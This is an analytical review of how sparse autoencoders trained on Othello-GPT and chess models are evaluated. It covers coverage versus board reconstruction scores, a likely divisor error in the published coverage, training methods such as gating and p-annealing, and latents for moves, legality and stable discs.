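Several latents together may reveal the state of a square even when no single latent detects it well. Karvonen and colleagues tested this in 2024 by reconstructing the board from all the latents active on a position and comparing the result with the real board. Their best F1 score was 0.95, although the best single latents for each property averaged 0.52.

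### The dictionaries

Karvonen and colleagues used Li and colleagues' original random-game model rather than an undertrained network like Huben's. They trained over 500 sparse autoencoders on it and over 500 on a chess model with the same architecture. Each autoencoder had 4,096 or 8,192 latents (expansion factors of 8 and 16), compared with 1,024 in Huben's. They trained each one on 300 million tokens, while Huben used four passes over 100,000 games, or fewer than 24 million tokens. The autoencoders differed in training method and sparsity penalty strength.

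All the dictionaries in the main comparison took their input from the residual stream after the sixth layer. On their download page, *othello_saes*, adamkarvonen files them under "layer_5", so the paper's layer 6 is probably the layer that Cao and colleagues, who count from zero, call layer 5.

Both scores require a list of properties to look for. For Othello, Karvonen and colleagues used 128, one for each player's disc on each square, with none for empty squares. They define the properties as black and white discs in the main text, but write in the appendix that the Othello scores use "mine" and "yours". The two descriptions are equivalent if White is always the player to move, and they say they took activations only from the token just before White's move.

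### How the two scores work

Both scores treat each latent as either on or off, using the thresholds described earlier, which range from 0% to 90% of the latent's maximum activation. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, a post by the paper's first author, reports that he used ten thresholds and measured each maximum over 256,000 tokens.

**Coverage** depends on the best single latent for each property. Let $\phi_{i,t}$ be the on/off signal of latent $i$ at threshold $t$, and let $G$ be the set of properties. Then

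$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\;\max_{t}\,\max_{i}\,F_1(\phi_{i,t};\,g).$$

Coverage is the highest F1 that any latent in the dictionary achieves for a property, such as "D5 is mine", averaged over all the properties. A score of 1 would mean that every property has its own perfect detector. The formula allows a different threshold for each property, while the version that Cao and colleagues give uses the same threshold for all of them. The difference is probably small, because the best threshold was usually 0%, 10% or 20%.

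**Board reconstruction** combines latents, and it works in two stages:

1. On a set of training games with known boards, find every property that holds at least 95% of the time when a given latent is on. These properties become the latent's labels.
2. On games not used for labelling, take every latent that is on at a position and place all the discs named in its labels. Compare the result with the real board using F1, then average over positions.

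The post describes 1,000 training games. A latent gets a label for a disc if the disc is nearly always present when the latent fires, even if the latent doesn't fire every time the disc is present. Many latents get no label, and some get several. Conference slides by Karvonen and colleagues show a chess latent labelled with both a black queen on D5 and a white pawn on D4.

The post shows one real chess latent at several thresholds. When the latent was active at all, the chance of a white knight on F3 was 98%, rising to 100% above 20% of the latent's maximum activation. The chance of a black bishop on G4 was 79% at the lowest threshold and 98% at 50% of the maximum. Raising the threshold gives this latent a second label but also makes it fire less often. A reader wondered whether the latent was really tracking a chess opening in which both pieces tend to stand on those squares. It would still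 get both labels, because a label means that a latent is reliable evidence for a piece, not necessarily that it represents the piece.

The 95% standard is arbitrary, as the post says, and it matches the final score of 0.95 only by coincidence. A reconstruction can be much less precise than the latents behind it, because a single active latent is enough to place a disc. Suppose two latents for the same disc each fire on 100 boards, and both are correct on the same 95 but wrong on different boards. Together they place the disc correctly 95 times and wrongly 10 times, so their joint precision is 90%. With five such latents, it would be 79%. A high score therefore requires most of the labelled latents to be well above 95% precision, or to make their mistakes on the same boards.

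### An example with two squares

The two scores can differ widely even for a dictionary that represents the board perfectly. For example, two squares, A and B, might each be "mine" on half of all boards, independently of each other. A dictionary could have three latents for them that never fire by mistake: one fires when both squares are mine, one when only A is, and one when only B is.

The "both" latent fires on a quarter of all boards. Whenever it fires, A is mine, so its precision for A is 1. But it fires on only half of the boards where A is mine, so its recall is 0.5, and its F1 is

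$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.5}{1 + 0.5} = 0.67 .$$

The "only A" latent gets the same score, and no latent does better. The same is true for B, so coverage is 0.67. For reconstruction, the "both" latent and the "only A" latent each get the label "A is mine", and at least one of them fires whenever A is mine. The reconstructions of A and B are both perfect, so the score is 1.

Larger groups of squares widen the gap. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for every pattern of "mine" in a group of $k$ such squares, except the pattern in which none is mine. Each latent that can detect A then fires on only $1/2^{k-1}$ of the boards where A is mine.

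| Squares in each group | Latents per group | Best F1 for A | Best AUROC for A | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

By Huben's standard of an AUROC above 0.9, the last three rows would contain no detectors. We would therefore expect low coverage together with high reconstruction if latents represented combinations of discs. Karvonen and colleagues explain their chess results this way, since many of their latents were precise for a configuration, such as a white pawn on E4 with a white knight on F3. According to the post, they designed the second score with this in mind. Studies have found that chess experts remember realistic positions very well but random arrangements of pieces poorly, which suggests that they store patterns rather than single squares, and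 a network might do the same.

### The results

The table gives the best score any dictionary reached, so the 0.52 and 0.95 may come from different dictionaries. The first row is a control in which Karvonen and colleagues trained autoencoders on a copy of each game model with random weights.

| Method | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
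| Autoencoder, random model | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Autoencoder, trained model | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probe | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

An appendix to the paper gives lower numbers for what seems to be the same chess comparison, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction, and doesn't explain the difference. The post repeats the 0.95 figure for Othello.

On a board with 32 discs, an F1 of 0.95 means about 1.6 missing discs and 1.6 wrong ones, if the two kinds of error are equally common. A disc assigned to the wrong player counts as one of each. If all the errors were like this, the dictionaries would get one or two squares wrong per board, while the probe, with an F1 of 0.99, would get about one wrong every three boards. The dictionaries recover most of the board but make about five times as many errors as the probe.

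Lucky matches between latents and discs are unlikely to explain the trained model's score of 0.95, even though labelling uses the true boards and searches thousands of latents. The search had just as many chances in the random model, where reconstruction reached only 0.08. Knowing only the latest move would give about the same score. The disc just played always belongs to the opponent of the player to move, so a latent that recognises the move "D3" is a precise detector of "D3 is theirs". A dictionary with only such latents would place one disc correctly on each board. On a board with $n$ discs its F1 would be $2/(n+1)$, which averages about 0.08 over a full game. The latest move is available in the activations even when the weights are random. The trained model's dictionaries also contain latents of this kind, and Karvonen and colleagues found many there that respond only to surface properties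 of the input, but they can account for only a small part of the 0.95.

Such a score can depend heavily on which properties are on the list, as in chess. The main chess score excludes pieces still on their starting squares, and a dictionary trained on the first layer, which holds very little information about the board, scored 0.01. With those pieces included, the same dictionary scored 0.52, because most pieces haven't moved early in a game and the length of the move list is enough to predict where they are. This shortcut is much less useful in Othello, which starts with only four discs.

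Karvonen and colleagues take the gap between the dictionaries' 0.95 and the linear probe's 0.99 as a sign that the dictionaries don't capture all of the model's board information. This is possible, but the two methods also infer the board differently. A linear probe uses all 512 activations and can weigh weak evidence for one state against weak evidence for another. Board reconstruction reduces each latent to on or off, discards every latent below the 95% standard, and cannot use one latent as evidence against another. It can therefore place both players' discs on the same square. Some of the missing information may be in the latents but lost when they are converted into a board. Training a linear probe on the autoencoder's output would show how much. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that other ways of recovering the board could give qualitatively different results.

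**The model's own neurons.** After submitting the paper, the first author ran the same scoring on the activations of the layer 6 MLP, without any autoencoder. The MLP is the part of a transformer layer that processes each position separately, and in this model it has 2,048 neurons. According to *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, the neurons did surprisingly well on both scores for Othello, though the autoencoders were better at reconstruction. Some of the board can therefore be read from individual neurons, so sparse training can't be credited with the whole 0.95. The residual stream has no such natural units, so an autoencoder is still needed to break it into units that can be scored.

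### Why 0.95 is not an improved "9 of 180"

The 5% of the board that sparse autoencoders found in March 2024 and the 95% they found a few months later can't be compared directly, because the two results use different measures. Huben counted square states that have a good detector to themselves, while Karvonen and colleagues' board reconstruction measures how many discs one can place correctly when any number of latents may contribute. As the example with two squares shows, a dictionary can score 0 on his count and 1 on theirs. Karvonen and colleagues also had a better game model, larger dictionaries and more training data, which may well have helped.

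The two tests also cover different square states. All nine of Huben's good latents detected empty squares. Board reconstruction has no labels for empty squares, so latents like these would add nothing to its score. The 0.95 therefore measures only how well occupied squares are identified, and Huben's dictionary had no good single detectors for those. The task is still not trivial, because placing every disc correctly also determines which squares are empty.

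Coverage is closer to what Huben measured, and it can be roughly converted to his metric, AUROC. If a latent never fires by mistake and fires on a fraction $r$ of the true cases, its F1 is $2r/(1+r)$. To meet Huben's standard, such a latent must fire on 80% of the true cases, which corresponds to an F1 of 0.89. An F1 of 0.52 corresponds to an AUROC of only 0.68. The conversion is crude because real latents sometimes fire by mistake, and because coverage is an average that could hide a few excellent detectors. Still, a coverage of 0.52 gives no reason to think that most square states had a detector that met Huben's standard. Karvonen and colleagues did not publish a count by that standard, so we don't know whether, or by how much, better models and dictionaries improved on his result.

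The effect of depth also seems to depend on the measure. Huben found the most good detectors at layers 2 and 3. For the post, the first author used the settings of a successful layer-6 dictionary to train one on each of the other layers. He reports that the amount of board information the dictionaries recovered rose and fell across layers as it does for linear probes, which do at least as well in the later layers as in the middle. Latents for single squares may become rarer with depth while the board remains readable from combinations of latents, but the two studies also differed in the model, the dictionary size and the squares tested.

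The reconstruction score of 0.95 and the coverage score of 0.52 measure different things, so the higher score doesn't show that coverage is a flawed measure. Reconstruction is the better test of whether a dictionary keeps the board information. Coverage matters more to someone who wants to look at one latent and know what it means, because they can learn little about D5 from a latent that is only one of dozens of partial detectors for it. The post also points out that nobody knows what coverage a perfect dictionary should have, and that a faithful dictionary might score well below 1 if the model itself represents combinations of discs.

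### The ceiling on coverage

There is a further problem with the 0.52. When Cao and colleagues used the scoring suite from the 2024 work, they found that it leaves out the "empty" properties but still divides by 192. Only 128 properties can contribute to the sum, so even a dictionary with a perfect detector for every disc would score

$$\frac{128}{192} = 0.667 .$$

If the same division produced the published 0.52, the true average F1 over the 128 properties that count was 0.52 × 192/128, or 0.78. By the rough translation above, that is an AUROC of about 0.82 instead of 0.68. This is still below Huben's standard, but close to the 0.83 that his best latents reached for occupied squares away from the corners.

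The 2024 paper's text is evidence against the correction. It defines coverage as an average over the chosen set of properties, which has 128 members for Othello. The table also gives the linear probe a coverage of 0.99, which would be impossible if the ceiling were 0.667. Either the whole table uses the right divisor, or Karvonen and colleagues scored the probes separately from the dictionaries.

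Cao and colleagues' results suggest that the 2024 paper also divided by 192. They rescored a large set of dictionaries, including ones released in 2024, and the highest coverage was about 0.5 with the division by 192. If the 2024 paper had divided by 128, its best dictionary, which it scored at 0.52, would have scored only about 0.35 in the later test. The highest scores could in principle have come from dictionaries that Cao and colleagues trained themselves, but the near match between 0.52 and 0.5 is easier to explain if both papers divided by the same number. Cao and colleagues evidently think so too, because they left their values uncorrected to keep them comparable with the 2024 ones.

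The random model's coverage of 0.27 is a weaker clue to the divisor. A latent that is always on has perfect recall, and its precision equals the share of boards where the property holds. Each player's disc is on a given square roughly a quarter of the time, so such a latent would have an average F1 of nearly 0.4. Compared with that, 0.27 is too low for a divisor of 128 but about right for 192. However, a sparse dictionary need not contain a latent that is always on, so this is weak evidence.

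The corrected value of 0.78 therefore seems more likely, but the published descriptions conflict, and only the scoring code behind the 2024 table could settle which value is right. Board reconstruction doesn't have this problem because F1 counts only correct placements, false placements and misses, so properties that never occur and that no latent predicts don't affect it.

### Two ways around the standard penalty

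Karvonen and colleagues developed these scores mainly to compare training methods. Their baseline was the standard autoencoder, whose L1 penalty makes latent activations smaller than the best reconstruction requires, a side effect called shrinkage.

One measure of shrinkage is the number $\gamma$ by which the autoencoder's output should be divided to bring it as close as possible to the original activations. A value of 1 means no systematic error, and a value below 1 means the output is too small. Karvonen and colleagues report values around 0.98 for chess and around 0.80 for Othello, so shrinkage was much worse for the Othello dictionaries. They suggest that the difference between the models or their data may be responsible.

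**Gated autoencoders.** Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, separate two decisions that the standard encoder makes together: which latents are on, and how strong they are. In the notation of the standard autoencoder, the latent activations become

$$\tilde f(x) = \mathbb{1}\big[W_{\text{gate}}(x - b_d) + b_{\text{gate}} > 0\big] \odot \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{mag}}(x - b_d) + b_{\text{mag}}\big).$$

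The first factor is a gate that is either 0 or 1 for each latent. The second sets each latent's strength, and $\odot$ multiplies the two factors elementwise. The L1 penalty applies only to the positive part of the gate's input, so it can switch a latent off without weakening the ones that stay on. Because a step from 0 to 1 provides no useful gradient, the loss includes an extra term that trains the gate's input to reconstruct the activation as well, using a frozen copy of the decoder. Each pass takes about 50% more computation than with a standard autoencoder.

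**p-annealing.** Karvonen and colleagues' own method keeps the standard architecture and changes the penalty during training. At training step $s$ the penalty is

$$\lambda_s \sum_i f_i(x)^{p_s},$$

where $p_s$ starts at 1 and falls to 0.2. With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary L1 penalty. As $p$ approaches 0, every positive activation contributes nearly 1 regardless of its size, so the sum approaches the number of active latents.

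Suppose the autoencoder can represent something with either one latent at strength 4 or four latents at strength 1. With $p = 1$, the penalty is 4 in both cases, before multiplying by $\lambda_s$. With $p = 0.2$, the penalty is $4^{0.2}$, or 1.32, for the single latent and still 4 for the four latents, so using fewer latents gives a lower penalty. The lower $p$ also penalises increases in strong activations less. Increasing an activation from 4 to 5 adds 1 to the penalty when $p = 1$, but only 0.06 when $p = 0.2$.

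Karvonen and colleagues kept $p$ at 1 for the first 10,000 of roughly 36,600 training steps, to get near a good solution, and then lowered it linearly. They didn't start with a low $p$ because the penalty is not convex when $p$ is below 1, which makes it easier for gradient descent to settle in a poor solution. They had seen this happen in early experiments.

A change in $p$ also changes the size of the penalty, so a constant $\lambda$ would make it too weak at one stage or too strong at another. To avoid this, they adjusted $\lambda$ whenever $p$ changed:

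$$\lambda_{s+1} = \lambda_s\,\frac{\sum f_i(x)^{p_s}}{\sum f_i(x)^{p_{s+1}}},$$

where both sums run over all latents and over a store of recent batches. The penalty on those batches is then the same before and after the change.

Annealing the penalty on the gate combines the two methods, which gives four training methods in all. Compared with constant L1 training, p-annealing consistently gave better coverage and a better trade-off between L0 and loss recovered. It reduced shrinkage about as much as gating did. It is less clear whether p-annealing beats gating on the new scores. Karvonen and colleagues call the two comparable in coverage, but elsewhere in the paper they say p-annealing is clearly better on their scores. For chess, the post reports that dictionaries trained with p-annealing usually had the best coverage, while the gated ones recovered more of the model's loss.

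Annealing probably improved coverage by changing which latents the dictionary learned, or on which boards they fired, rather than directly by strengthening activations. Each threshold is a fraction of the latent's own maximum, so halving all of a latent's activations would leave its on/off signal unchanged.

### Differences that L0 and loss recovered miss

The clearest case for the new scores, coverage and board reconstruction, comes from dictionary size. Dictionaries with 8,192 latents did better on both scores than those with 4,096, as one would expect, for both chess and Othello. In the plots of these scores for the standard method, the larger dictionaries form a separate line above the smaller ones. But when Karvonen and colleagues plotted loss recovered against L0, the two sizes looked equally good.

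Coverage takes the best latent for each property, so adding latents to a dictionary can never lower it, and some improvement would occur even if the extra latents were no better than the others. This is less of a concern for reconstruction, where extra latents can also place discs wrongly. The results therefore give some support to the commenter who urged Huben to use a much larger dictionary, though the other team that varied the expansion factor on the same model saw no change in single-latent results.

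The old and new measures otherwise agree. Plots of loss recovered against L0 typically rise steeply and then flatten. At the bend, a dictionary reconstructs the model's activations well with few active latents. Coverage and board reconstruction were both highest around this bend, and Karvonen and colleagues also found the latents there easiest to interpret when inspected by hand. L0 and loss recovered are therefore a reasonable guide to finding good dictionaries within one family, but not to choosing the best family.

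### Eight architectures at the same sparsity

Cao and colleagues extended the comparison to eight architectures in 2026, because they wanted to know which dictionaries help to detect illegal moves. Four were the methods from the 2024 paper: standard, gated, p-annealed, and gated with p-annealing. The others enforce sparsity without an L1 penalty:

- **TopK** is the ordinary top-k method from Quaisley's comparison, which keeps only the $k$ largest activations.
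- **BatchTopK** applies the limit to a whole batch, so one input can use more latents than another as long as the average is $k$.
- **SpaDE** gives each latent a prototype, a point in activation space, and scores the latent by the squared distance between the prototype and the input. A function called sparsemax then turns the scores into activations that sum to 1, with most of them exactly zero.
- **CosineSpaDE**, their own variant, uses the angle between prototype and input instead of the distance.

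All of them had 8,192 latents, but their L0 differed enormously at default settings, so a direct comparison would have confused the effect of architecture with the effect of sparsity. Cao and colleagues therefore scored many trained versions of each architecture on the equally weighted average of coverage, board reconstruction, loss recovered and variance explained. They averaged the L0 values of the best-scoring version of each architecture, which gave 219.16, and then chose the version of each architecture closest to that target. The eight selected dictionaries had between 184 and 260 active latents. CosineSpaDE was at the bottom of this range because no setting could make it much denser.

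The eight dictionaries were matched for sparsity at an L0 of about 219, but their board reconstruction scores ranged from 0.464 (fewer than half the discs recovered) to 0.938 (nearly all of them). Quaisley had found no obvious link between sparsity and the number of single-square detectors across his methods, and the same holds here for whole boards.

The high end roughly confirms the 0.95 from 2024. Different authors obtained it on another set of 1,000 held-out games, using a slightly different procedure in which a latent needs at least ten positions to be labeled and the F1 is pooled over all squares and positions instead of averaged over boards. It isn't an independent replication, because Karvonen and colleagues had released five of the eight dictionaries (the four from the paper's methods and the TopK one), and the scoring suite was also theirs.

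The low end is harder to interpret because Cao and colleagues selected each dictionary for its sparsity, not its score, which put any architecture that works best at a much lower or higher L0 at a disadvantage. Their own three dictionaries also took standardised activations as input, while the five older ones took raw activations. The range shows that dictionaries of equal sparsity can differ greatly in how much of the board this rule recovers from them, but it is not a fair ranking of the architectures.

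The target of 219 active latents is the average for the best all-round dictionaries in this comparison. It is far above the 64 that one latent per square would need and the 122 that Huben accepted. The high number may partly reflect how Cao and colleagues chose these dictionaries, since loss recovered and variance explained both tend to improve when more latents are active. But it also fits the other evidence that the dictionaries spread the board over many overlapping latents. Even across the full sweep, where sparsity varied, the best coverage was near 0.5, or about 0.75 after correcting for the ceiling.

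## Inspecting what the latents respond to: legal moves, flipped discs and patterns

For coverage, board reconstruction and Huben's count, researchers start from a list of square states and look for latents that match them. They can also start from a latent, collect the boards on which it fires and identify what those boards have in common. They have found latents this way for the latest move, the discs it flipped, legal moves and groups of squares. Many of these latents would score badly as detectors of any single square. Most of this work describes only a few latents, but a 2026 thesis reports an attempt to describe all of them.

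### Latent types in a smaller model

A month before Huben's report, He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained dictionaries on a smaller Othello-GPT. It had 6 layers, 128 dimensions and about 1.2 million parameters, compared with 25.3 million in Li and colleagues' original model. They trained it on about a billion random games and report 99.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% for the original.

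Huben and Karvonen had trained their dictionaries on the residual stream, whereas He et al. trained a separate dictionary of 1,024 latents on the output of each attention layer and each MLP. The latents of He et al. therefore describe what each attention layer or MLP adds to the residual stream, not everything that has accumulated there. Each label gives the latent's layer (counting from 0), component and number, so L1M158 is latent 158 in the MLP of layer 1, and L1A626 is latent 626 in the attention output of the same layer.

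To interpret a latent, they ran the model on 1.2 million positions and kept the 2,048 on which the latent fired most strongly. They thought that looking at single boards easily leads to false patterns, so they plotted statistics over all 2,048: whose turn it was, the latest move, the legal moves, the average contents of each square, the flipped discs, the empty squares and the length of the game. For L0A622, the latest move was F1 in all 2,048 positions, so they labelled the latent "current move = F1".

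| What the latent responds to | Where | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Latest move | Mainly layer 0 | L0A53: G3 |
| Latest move and the disc it flips | Mainly layer 0 | L0M996: A4, flipping the disc above; L0M195: C1, flipping the disc to the right; L0M205: C1, flipping the disc diagonally up and to the right |
| Owner of a square | Layers 1 to 4 | L1A626: F1 is theirs; L1M158: E2 is mine |
| Empty square | Attention in layer 5 | L5A336: C3 is empty |
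| Legal move | MLP in layer 5 | L5M733: B3 is legal |

Their diagrams have row A at the bottom, so the disc above A4 is on B4. The column numbers seem to start at 0 in some labels and at 1 in others, which makes some exact squares uncertain.

The types mostly appear in the same order as the steps a program would take to work out the legal moves. The latents for empty squares are an exception. They appear late, even though Nanda and colleagues could read whether a square was empty right after the first layer's attention heads. Perhaps the last layers need this information again to rule out occupied squares, but nobody has tested this.

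The flip latents are narrower than the feature that Nanda and colleagues found with a probe, which covers every flip of a given disc, wherever the move was. L0M195 fires only when the move was on C1 and the flipped disc is immediately to its right. Moves from up to eight directions and several distances can flip a disc in the middle of the board, so a dictionary would need many latents like L0M195 to cover all its flips. Some latents cover more than one square. L1M379 indicates that C3 has just flipped and that both C3 and D4 are now mine, and L2A474 covers six squares.

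These descriptions are based on the 0.17% of positions where each latent fires most strongly. We can learn little from them about what a latent means when it fires weakly, which may be less clear, or about how often it stays off when the described state is present. The dictionaries were also far from ideal. About 75% of the latents were dead, while the reconstruction was nearly perfect, and He and colleagues suspect that their sparsity penalty was too weak. They estimate that about 1,000 latents were active at each position across all the dictionaries, which would be roughly a third of the live ones.

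### Finding every type without finding every square

He and colleagues claim that their dictionaries contain "*all* types of features" that earlier work had found with probes. Taken literally, this seems correct. The probing studies they cite found the states "mine", "theirs" and "empty", and the table has an example of each. Flipped discs also appear, but only together with particular moves. In a separate analysis of attention, He and colleagues found latents that indicate which player made the latest move, such as L0A659 for White and L0A195 for Black.

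However, a type counts as found if even one latent detects it, so three latents could be enough, although there are 192 square states. He et al. report "many" latents for the board but not how many squares these cover. Joseph Bloom made the same point when he told Huben about the paper. By the standard He et al. use, Huben's runs also found every type, since they included good detectors for empty squares and for the owners of corner discs.

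The claim to have found all types is therefore compatible with the count of 9 out of 180. We can't tell how many latents in the table would have met Huben's standard of an AUROC above 0.9, because He and colleagues did not score them against all boards.

### Legal moves and empty squares

Huben expected his dictionary of 1,024 latents to include some that detect whether a move is legal, because there are only 60 moves to predict. He found several latents that were decent detectors of a legal move. But when he plotted how strongly they fired on different boards, he found that they mostly detected that the square was empty.

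A latent for an empty square is easy to confuse with one for a legal move because a legal move always goes to an empty square. A latent for "D3 is empty" fires on every board where D3 is legal, so as a predictor of legality it is wrong only when D3 is empty but a move there would flank nothing. Huben's density plot for latent 722 and position 26 clearly showed this confound. For other latents, the distributions he compared were nearly identical.

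A simple calculation shows how well such a latent can score. Suppose it fires with equal strength whenever the square is empty and never otherwise. If $f$ is the fraction of non-legal cases on which it fires, its AUROC as a detector of legality is

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \frac{f}{2}.$$

If a square is empty on 20 of every 100 boards and a legal move on 10 of those, the latent fires on 10 of the 90 boards where the move is not legal. Then $f$ is 0.11 and the AUROC is 0.94, which would pass Huben's standard even though the latent carries no information about flanking. This wrong explanation scores better when the square is empty on fewer boards.

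One control is to compute the AUROC only on boards where the square is empty. The example latent's AUROC would then drop to 0.5, while that of a latent that tracks legality would stay high.

He and colleagues did not run this control for L5M733, their latent for "B3 is legal". Their method still offers some protection, because if the latent merely detected that B3 was empty, B3 should be illegal on many of the 2,048 boards that activate it most strongly. They also report that latents of this type directly raise the model's output for the corresponding move, which fits legality somewhat better than emptiness.

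The blog post *othello gpt 1* (2025) gives a clearer example of a unit that responds to flanking. Neuron 415 in the layer-5 MLP fires strongly when F2 is empty, F3 is theirs and F4 is mine, and raises the prediction for F2. It covers only one of the ways F2 can become legal, since the flanked line can run in another direction or contain more discs. Each unit in a dictionary of this kind would detect legality with high precision but miss most of the cases where a move is legal, as latents for combinations of discs do.

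### Detecting illegal moves

Cao and colleagues separated legality from emptiness in their labels. They sort illegal moves by the rule that the move breaks:

- **R1:** the square is already occupied.
- **R2:** the square is empty, but the move flanks nothing.
- **R3:** the move would have been legal for the other player.

Strictly, R3 is a special case of R2. The training data used positions from 800 games, with the actual move replaced by an illegal move of each class and all earlier moves left unchanged. Linear probes were then trained on the layer-5 activations at the illegal move.

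A probe that classified moves as legal or illegal reached an AUROC of 0.942 and an accuracy of 89.0% on held-out games. A second probe, which also identified the broken rule, was 77.6% accurate, compared with 25% for guessing. Both probes read the activations after the model has received the move, so they show that the activations reflect whether the last move was legal. They don't test whether a latent such as L5M733 marks a square as a legal next move.

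The second probe did worst on occupied squares, with an F1 of 0.64. This is surprising because whether a square is occupied can be read from the move list alone, while checking for flanking requires the board state. Neither kind of illegal move occurs in the training games, so perhaps the model has no consistent way of representing a second disc on the same square.

Cao and colleagues also point out that the directions for the three kinds of violation have negative cosine similarities with one another, which they attribute to the classes being mutually exclusive. The negative similarities are partly a result of how they computed the directions. They subtracted the average of the four class vectors from each one, and vectors that sum to zero must on average point away from each other.

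They also built a detector that needs no examples of illegal moves. It uses the distance that the activation $z_t$ travels from one move to the next:

$$d_t = \lVert z_t - z_{t-1} \rVert_2, \qquad g_t = -\frac{d_t - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}.$$

Here $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of this distance at move $t$ in legal games. A high $g_t$ means an unusually short step, which the detector treats as suspicious. The final score for move $t$ is the average of $g$ over that move and the next three, minus the average over the four moves before it, multiplied by a constant.

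On raw activations, this score separates illegal from legal moves with an AUROC of 0.681. It works best for moves that flank nothing (about 0.76) and worst for occupied squares (about 0.60). One possible reason is that the model has less to change in its board representation when a move flanks nothing, since such a move flips no discs and a legal move flips at least one. Cao and colleagues leave the cause to future work.

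They then measured the same distance between the latent activations of the eight sparsity-matched dictionaries. Several did better than the raw activations, and the gated autoencoder did best, at about 0.75, but this is still too low to detect illegal moves reliably. On raw activations, the threshold with the best balance of errors also flags 37% of the legal moves used as controls. The score also depends on three moves after the suspicious one. In the test games these came from the original game, so they may not fit the new board. Some of the signal may therefore come from these later moves.

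The detector adds up changes over all 8,192 latents, so the gain doesn't mean that any single latent tracks legality. Nobody has published a test of whether single latents distinguish legal moves from empty squares where a disc would flank nothing, although the labels from Cao and colleagues would make this easy to test.

### Lines and groups of squares

Huben found his most striking latent among those that pointed roughly the same way as a probe direction but were poor detectors of any square. Its activations fell into two clear groups, neither of which matched "mine", "theirs" or "empty" for a single square. On the boards where it fired most strongly, all five squares from F2 to F6 held white discs.

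Huben also found boards where the latent fired more weakly, at an activation of 12. On these boards, the white discs were on E2 to E6, next to the F squares. He was astonished that even this partial activation made sense. Lee and colleagues found that neighbouring squares tend to have similar vectors in the activations. This may explain the weaker firing, because a latent that adds up evidence for the F squares could also pick up some from the E squares.

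The latent detects single squares poorly. For example, it is inactive on most boards where F4 is white. Huben identified the line pattern from examples and did not measure how often the latent fires when all five discs are present, so we don't know how well it detects the line.

It is also unclear how common such latents are. Huben could not analyse the vast majority of his latents, since people don't see themes in Othello boards as readily as in text, and he mostly had to write a program for each hypothesis. The commenter who had trained small dictionaries on Li and colleagues' model reported that latents in later layers usually respond to combinations of a few nearby squares. This agrees with the six squares of L2A474, but the commenter gave no numbers.

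### Stable discs

Du and colleagues looked for latents that detect stability, a concept from Othello strategy. A disc is stable if it cannot be flipped for the rest of the game. Corner discs are always stable, which is why strong players value them. No one had published a probe for stability, so finding a latent for it would show that a dictionary can reveal something new about the model.

They used three rules to label the stable discs on 104,000 boards. A disc counts as stable if it is in a corner, on the edge next to a stable disc, or in the interior with all eight neighbours stable. They then looked for latents whose AUROC for the stability of the disc on some square was above 0.8, a stricter threshold than the 0.7 they had used for the contents of squares. A latent that never fires when the disc isn't stable has to fire on 60% of the stable cases to reach 0.8.

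The edge rule ignores colour, so it counts some discs as stable that can still be flipped. Suppose Black has a disc in the corner A1, White has one on A2, and A3 is empty. The rule counts the white disc as stable because it is next to a corner disc. But Black can flip it by playing A3, which traps it between two black discs.

The interior rule has the opposite problem. Every interior square has neighbours that are also in the interior, so if one starts from the corners and works inwards, no interior disc can be the first to qualify, even on a full board. The code may have handled this differently, but all the squares in the published lists of top scores are on the edge.

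In practice, "stable" seems to mean that an unbroken row of discs of any colour connects an edge square to an occupied corner. The corner itself counts as stable whenever it is occupied. The latents with the best scores seem to detect this simpler feature. In one layer-2 dictionary, latent 917 has an AUROC of 0.948 for the corner A8, and its score falls steadily along the edge, from 0.907 at B8 to 0.851 at F8. A latent that only detects a disc on A8 should produce the same pattern, because the row has to start from an occupied corner and is less likely to reach squares further away.

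Du and colleagues concede that their stability latents may be made up of simpler features, such as particular arrangements of edge and corner discs. That seems more likely, since the model was trained on random games, where a strategic concept has no obvious use. One could test whether the latents represent stability itself by labelling stability with disc colours taken into account and scoring edge squares only on boards where the nearby corner is occupied.

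The results also varied between the two random seeds they tried. They conclude that stability appears mainly in layers 2 to 4 (numbered from 1), while layers 5 to 8 do not seem to learn it. But with the second seed, latent 67 passed the threshold for six or seven squares in every layer from 4 to 8, and latent 369 passed for five to seven squares in layers 5 to 8. Even with the first seed, latent 349 passed for 13 squares in layer 5. The edge and corner latents appear with both seeds, so the variation mostly weakens the claim about layers.

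### Fitting a decision tree to every latent

Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, replaced inspection by eye with an automatic search for a rule that predicts when a latent fires. The thesis uses Othello on a smaller, 6-by-6 board and a 6-layer transformer with 128 dimensions, trained on about 5.7 million random games. When there are $k$ legal moves, 99.62% of the model's top $k$ predictions are legal. Linear probes predict the board state from its activations with up to 98.0% accuracy.

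Zhang trained two kinds of dictionary for each layer. The sparse autoencoders work on the residual stream after the layer. The transcoders replace the layer's MLP, so they take its input and predict its output through a sparse set of latents. Both have 8,192 latents, an expansion factor of 64, and both use JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own learned threshold $\theta_i$:

$$h_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

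where $z_i$ is the latent's input from the encoder. Training did not reward accurate reconstruction of the activations. It minimised the transformer's prediction error with the dictionary in place, plus a penalty on the number of active latents. With any one of the twelve dictionaries inserted, the share of legal predictions stayed at 99.3% or higher.

The search uses about 700 yes-or-no properties of a position. They cover the contents of each square, the discs that just flipped, the directions of the flips, the last six moves, the stage of the game, and the numbers of discs and legal moves. For each latent, Zhang collected equal numbers of positions with the latent on and off, then fitted decision trees, which predict whether the latent is on from a series of up to ten questions about these properties. If several trees had an F1 of at least 0.99, Zhang kept the shallowest.

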